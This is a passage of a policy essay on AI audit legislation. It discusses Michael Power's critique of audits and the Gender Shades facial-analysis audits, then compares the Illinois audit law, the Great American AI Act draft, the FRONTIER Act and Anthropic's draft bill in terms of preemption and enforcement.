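Part of AI Now's objection would apply even if auditors were well funded, independent and had full access. Legislators have limited time, and AI Now feared that work on audits would displace work on stronger rules. An audit law requires a company to go through a procedure, which usually costs it much less than an order to stop selling a product. A company that passes can show the result to customers and officials who might otherwise ask for a ban.

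Some large developers seem comfortable with audits. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the Illinois audit law. But the trade group NetChoice fought the bill, and a company's support for an audit doesn't show that it would otherwise have faced a stronger rule. To prove that audits displace stronger rules, critics need a case in which a legislature had a stronger rule, or was close to one, and settled for an audit.

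### Checking as a ritual

The best-known account of how checking can become an empty ritual is *The Audit Society* (1997), by the British accounting scholar Michael Power. It examines how Britain began to audit hospitals, schools and universities much as it audited company accounts. Power argued that people's faith in these audits went well beyond any evidence that they worked. An auditor can't watch every surgeon, so the auditor checks the hospital's own system of checks, which Power calls the control of control. The hospital responds by producing the records that auditors want, and these may reveal little about the surgery.

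Power describes two ways audits can go wrong. In "decoupling", an organisation sets up a department to deal with the auditors and carries on as before everywhere else. In "colonisation", the audit changes the organisation too much, so that staff do whatever is easiest to document. Both could happen at a frontier AI developer. Its compliance team could maintain a perfect safety framework that its researchers never read, while its testers choose tests that produce a simple score over open-ended searches for new dangers.

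PwC's favourable report on Facebook fits this description well, since PwC checked the controls that Facebook's managers had described. Power also noticed that when audits fail, people tend to demand more audits instead of asking whether auditing was the right tool. The FTC partly followed this pattern after the Cambridge Analytica scandal by ordering stricter assessments, though it also fined Facebook $5 billion.

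Power explains how an audit could calm people without making them safer. But his argument is an interpretation of British institutions, and it can't show what would have happened without the audits. The hospitals might have had firmer rules, or no outside checks at all.

### A cheap audit that changed products

The usual counterexample is *Gender Shades*, the 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that tested whether commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph works equally well for everyone. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, labelled each by sex and skin type, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

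All three products had error rates of at most 0.8 percent on light-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 percent on dark-skinned women. An overall score would have hidden this gap. Microsoft's product was right about 94 percent of the time across the whole set, and a buyer who saw only that figure would have thought well of it.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, about six months after the first results came out, and published the comparison as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added two companies to the test.

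| Product | Error rate on dark-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

Every company that the first audit named had improved, two of them sharply. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, could have read the same published method, but their products still made mistakes at about the rate the others had before. The contrast suggests that public embarrassment helped, though it doesn't prove that the audit caused the change, because the named companies may already have been working on the problem.

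The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, ran an even cheaper test that July, which it said cost $12.33. It used Amazon's software to compare photographs of every member of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched 28 of the members. Amazon objected that the group had used too low a confidence setting for police work.

### Whether the audits led to bans

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first American city to ban its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. Oakland, Boston, Portland and others followed. In June 2020 IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell to the police until Congress passed a law. Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely.

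Myers West has cited local bans like these as evidence that bright-line rules work. If audits helped bring about the bans, her example counts against the idea that audits displace stronger rules.

Audits probably helped. They gave campaigners error rates to cite, and the sponsors of Boston's ban pointed to the technology's mistakes on people with dark skin. But the companies acted within weeks of the police killing of George Floyd, more than two years after *Gender Shades*. San Francisco's ordinance also included an objection to constant government monitoring, which a more accurate system would make worse. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying a suspect, so *Gender Shades* didn't directly test what the police were using. The audits were one of several influences, and nobody can say how much they mattered.

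An argument based on error rates also gets weaker when the vendor fixes the errors. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using facial recognition unless the legislature specifically authorised it. A year later the legislature did so, on condition that the software scored at least 98 percent for accuracy in NIST's tests, with little variation between demographic groups. This is close to what critics of audits predict. A technical test replaced a near-total ban, and it addressed the complaint about bias but not the complaint that the police could now watch people more effectively.

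Bans can also be undone without audits. New Orleans relaxed its ban in 2022 after a rise in violent crime. In 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the city's police had also been receiving live alerts from a private camera network, despite the remaining limits. In 2024 the *Post* had reported that San Francisco's police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches for them, none of which produced a match. That is presumably far fewer searches in about five years than the department would have run without the ban. Even so, a bright-line rule needs someone to notice when officials go around it, and in both cities journalists did much of that work.

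*Gender Shades* shows that an audit can lead to stronger rules under favourable conditions. No company had hired the researchers, although Gebru worked at Microsoft Research, part of one of the companies they tested. They published their results in full, and the audit had no legal role that a company could cite as a reason to avoid stronger rules. Under the Illinois law, an auditor will report to the developer, which will then publish a redacted version that may be much less useful to campaigners.

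### The Great American AI Act

Congress is now considering whether to offer audits in exchange for limits on state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year pause on state AI regulation from a budget bill, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) recounts. That pause would have replaced the state laws with almost nothing. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft that offered the states more in return for limits on their laws.

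Under their Great American AI Act, large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO to check whether they follow their safety frameworks and whether those frameworks are adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing centre in the Commerce Department, would license the IVOs and receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. For three years, the Act would also preempt state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, meaning states could not enforce them.

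Supporters of the exchange want to avoid what Representative Erin Houchin called a "patchwork of fifty different state laws" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). A better argument for it concerns competence. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the legal researcher Charlie Bullock says that Illinois gave no agency the power to write detailed rules for auditors, and expects auditors there to compete to cause clients the least trouble. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards for audits and withdraw licences, and would gain expertise that the country may need quickly if AI becomes more dangerous.

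Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it preempts state law so broadly. Courts look at what a state law does as well as what it claims to do. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court threw out a California ban on selling certain meat because in effect it regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, courts might strike down a state law on chatbots for children if companies could comply only by changing how they train their models. Trahan's office said the draft would also override a California law that makes companies publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

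The states would also lose the chance to pass stronger laws later. Bullock expects them to do so between 2027 and 2029, as the risks become harder to deny. Congress moves slowly, so a federal audit law could fix the standards of 2026 in place for years. Bullock would accept a narrower trade in which federal rules on audits, disclosure and incident reporting replace only the state rules on those subjects.

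The draft was also weak on enforcing audit findings. A developer could face penalties for failing to hire an auditor or hand over records, but Bullock couldn't tell whether it would have to do anything if the auditor found its safeguards inadequate. If not, the states would have given up enforceable laws in exchange for advice that developers could ignore.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require large frontier developers to hire an auditor each year to check whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed IVO to judge whether their frameworks are good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months to the Commerce Department and the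 developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften the report first.

Under the bill, a framework is good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which leaves a lot to the auditor's judgment. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could argue that the benefits justify a considerable risk, and the auditor would have to put a value on cures that don't exist yet.

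The bill gives the government a stronger response to the worst findings. An IVO that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model immediately, and a developer that ignored the order could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. For a serious weakness that doesn't pose an imminent risk, the developer must explain what it plans to do, and the IVO must say whether the plan is adequate. But the bill doesn't clearly require the developer to fix the weakness, though federal regulations might.

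Under the FRONTIER Act, states would lose only the power to impose new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, have outsiders audit them, and report incidents. The sponsors aimed this restriction at the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. State laws protecting children would survive. This is close to the exchange Bullock had said would be fair, and it shows that legislators can keep an audit requirement while preempting less state law in exchange.

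The clause appears to let states ban a dangerous practice, as long as the ban doesn't depend on outside approval. If courts read it that way, FRONTIER would displace state audits but not bright-line rules, which is nearly the opposite of what AI Now feared.

The bill still gives up a good deal. Its preemption clause has no end date, whereas the earlier one would have expired after three years. The new clause also covers every AI developer, while the federal audit duty covers only those that have spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer with $600 million in annual revenue that has spent $800 million on AI over that period. Under FRONTIER, the same developer would need no audit, and no state could require one. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if smaller companies learned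 to build equally dangerous models.

Timing could create another gap. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, the state rules would apparently stop applying immediately, but developers would have until 1 January 2028 to publish federal frameworks and hire their first auditors. The IVOs would start later still, because the department has to license them first. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June about overriding state laws before there are assessors and testing methods to replace them.

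FRONTIER would also restrict the federal government. Bullock recounts that in June the Trump administration used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Under FRONTIER, federal officials could restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe only through an emergency order. This would protect companies from improvised decisions, and Beier and MacCarthy also want to tie export controls to a proper legal framework. But losing the other ways to restrict a model would be serious if the Secretary were reluctant to act.

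People harmed in a catastrophe would mostly lose the right to sue the IVO as well. They would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, a high standard. To partly offset this, an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected and it hadn't warned about the problem.

The bill has drawn support from advocates of private verification, including Fathom. The Foundation for American Innovation likes that the bill licenses verifiers instead of fixing technical standards in law, where they would soon go out of date. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) instead proposes that government examiners test the models and judge the frameworks themselves. Private verifiers might later assist them, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The bill was still in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's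 *US HB9925* (2026).

### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October *Politico* published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would require independent evaluators to examine frontier developers periodically and report any imminent danger within 72 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

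The evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence. They could certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model, as Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Little would then stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators.

Under Anthropic's draft, the department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the model posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The court would decide for itself, without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that an order might do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode complained that the draft didn't also require the court to weigh the harm of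 leaving the model in use. FRONTIER uses almost the same figures, but lets the Secretary act before the court reviews the decision.

The draft would override much the same state laws as FRONTIER would, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. If so, the public would be giving up stronger powers that it already has in exchange for audits.

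Anthropic called the bill "sensible policies" that it had been recommending since June. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said that congressional offices had asked to see the company's proposals as a bill, and that the text left out some things Anthropic would like to become law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic also had a reasonable motive for wanting a court to decide, since it had recently lost a product to a sudden government order, but the same protection would apply when the government was right.

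Hashim credits the draft with improving on FRONTIER in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research. After the criticism, Cimino said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. More precise wording would help the states, but it wouldn't by itself give evaluators a licensing system or make it easier for the government to stop a model.

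### How to read an audit bill

Whether an audit law displaces stronger rules depends mainly on what legislators give up to get it. Illinois gave up almost nothing, because its audit law leaves the state free to pass stricter rules and defers to a federal system only if the state accepts that system as equivalent. California legislators stayed interested in auditors after the state's 2026 laws, and proposed the much stronger Assure Act within months. The first version of SB 813 would have given up more, by offering certified developers legal protection when people sued them.

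| | What developers must do | What the law would give up | Who could tighten the standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit against their own framework | Almost nothing | The state legislature |
| Great American AI Act draft | Regular audits by a licensed IVO | State laws on AI development, for three years; suits against IVOs | A federal agency |
| FRONTIER Act | Yearly audit; the very largest also need a licensed IVO | State rules on three subjects, with no end date; other federal ways to stop a model; most suits against IVOs | A federal agency |
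| Anthropic's draft | Periodic evaluation by self-certified evaluators | Similar state rules, plus state power to suspend a model | Congress only |

A reader can start with what the bill takes away and read the audit provisions later. In FRONTIER, the relevant clauses have headings such as "Relationship to State laws", "Exclusivity" and "Immunity from suit". The reader can then list every existing or possible rule those clauses would remove and check whether the new audits cover the same companies and dangers. If the clauses apply to all developers but the audits apply only to the richest, some companies will end up with less supervision than before.

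If a bill preempts state law on signature but starts its audits a year later, companies face neither the state rules nor the federal audits during that year. Legislators could close this gap by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins. They could also make preemption expire if the audits are not taking place.

Suppose an auditor working under the bill finds that a model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons often fail, but no attack is imminent. If the developer only has to write a reply, the audit is a poor substitute for any rule that would have required a repair. Beier and MacCarthy propose a stronger requirement, that a frontier model have a government licence based on an audit. But they would treat an audit as approved after a set time, so an agency without enough staff to read the report could approve a dangerous model by default.
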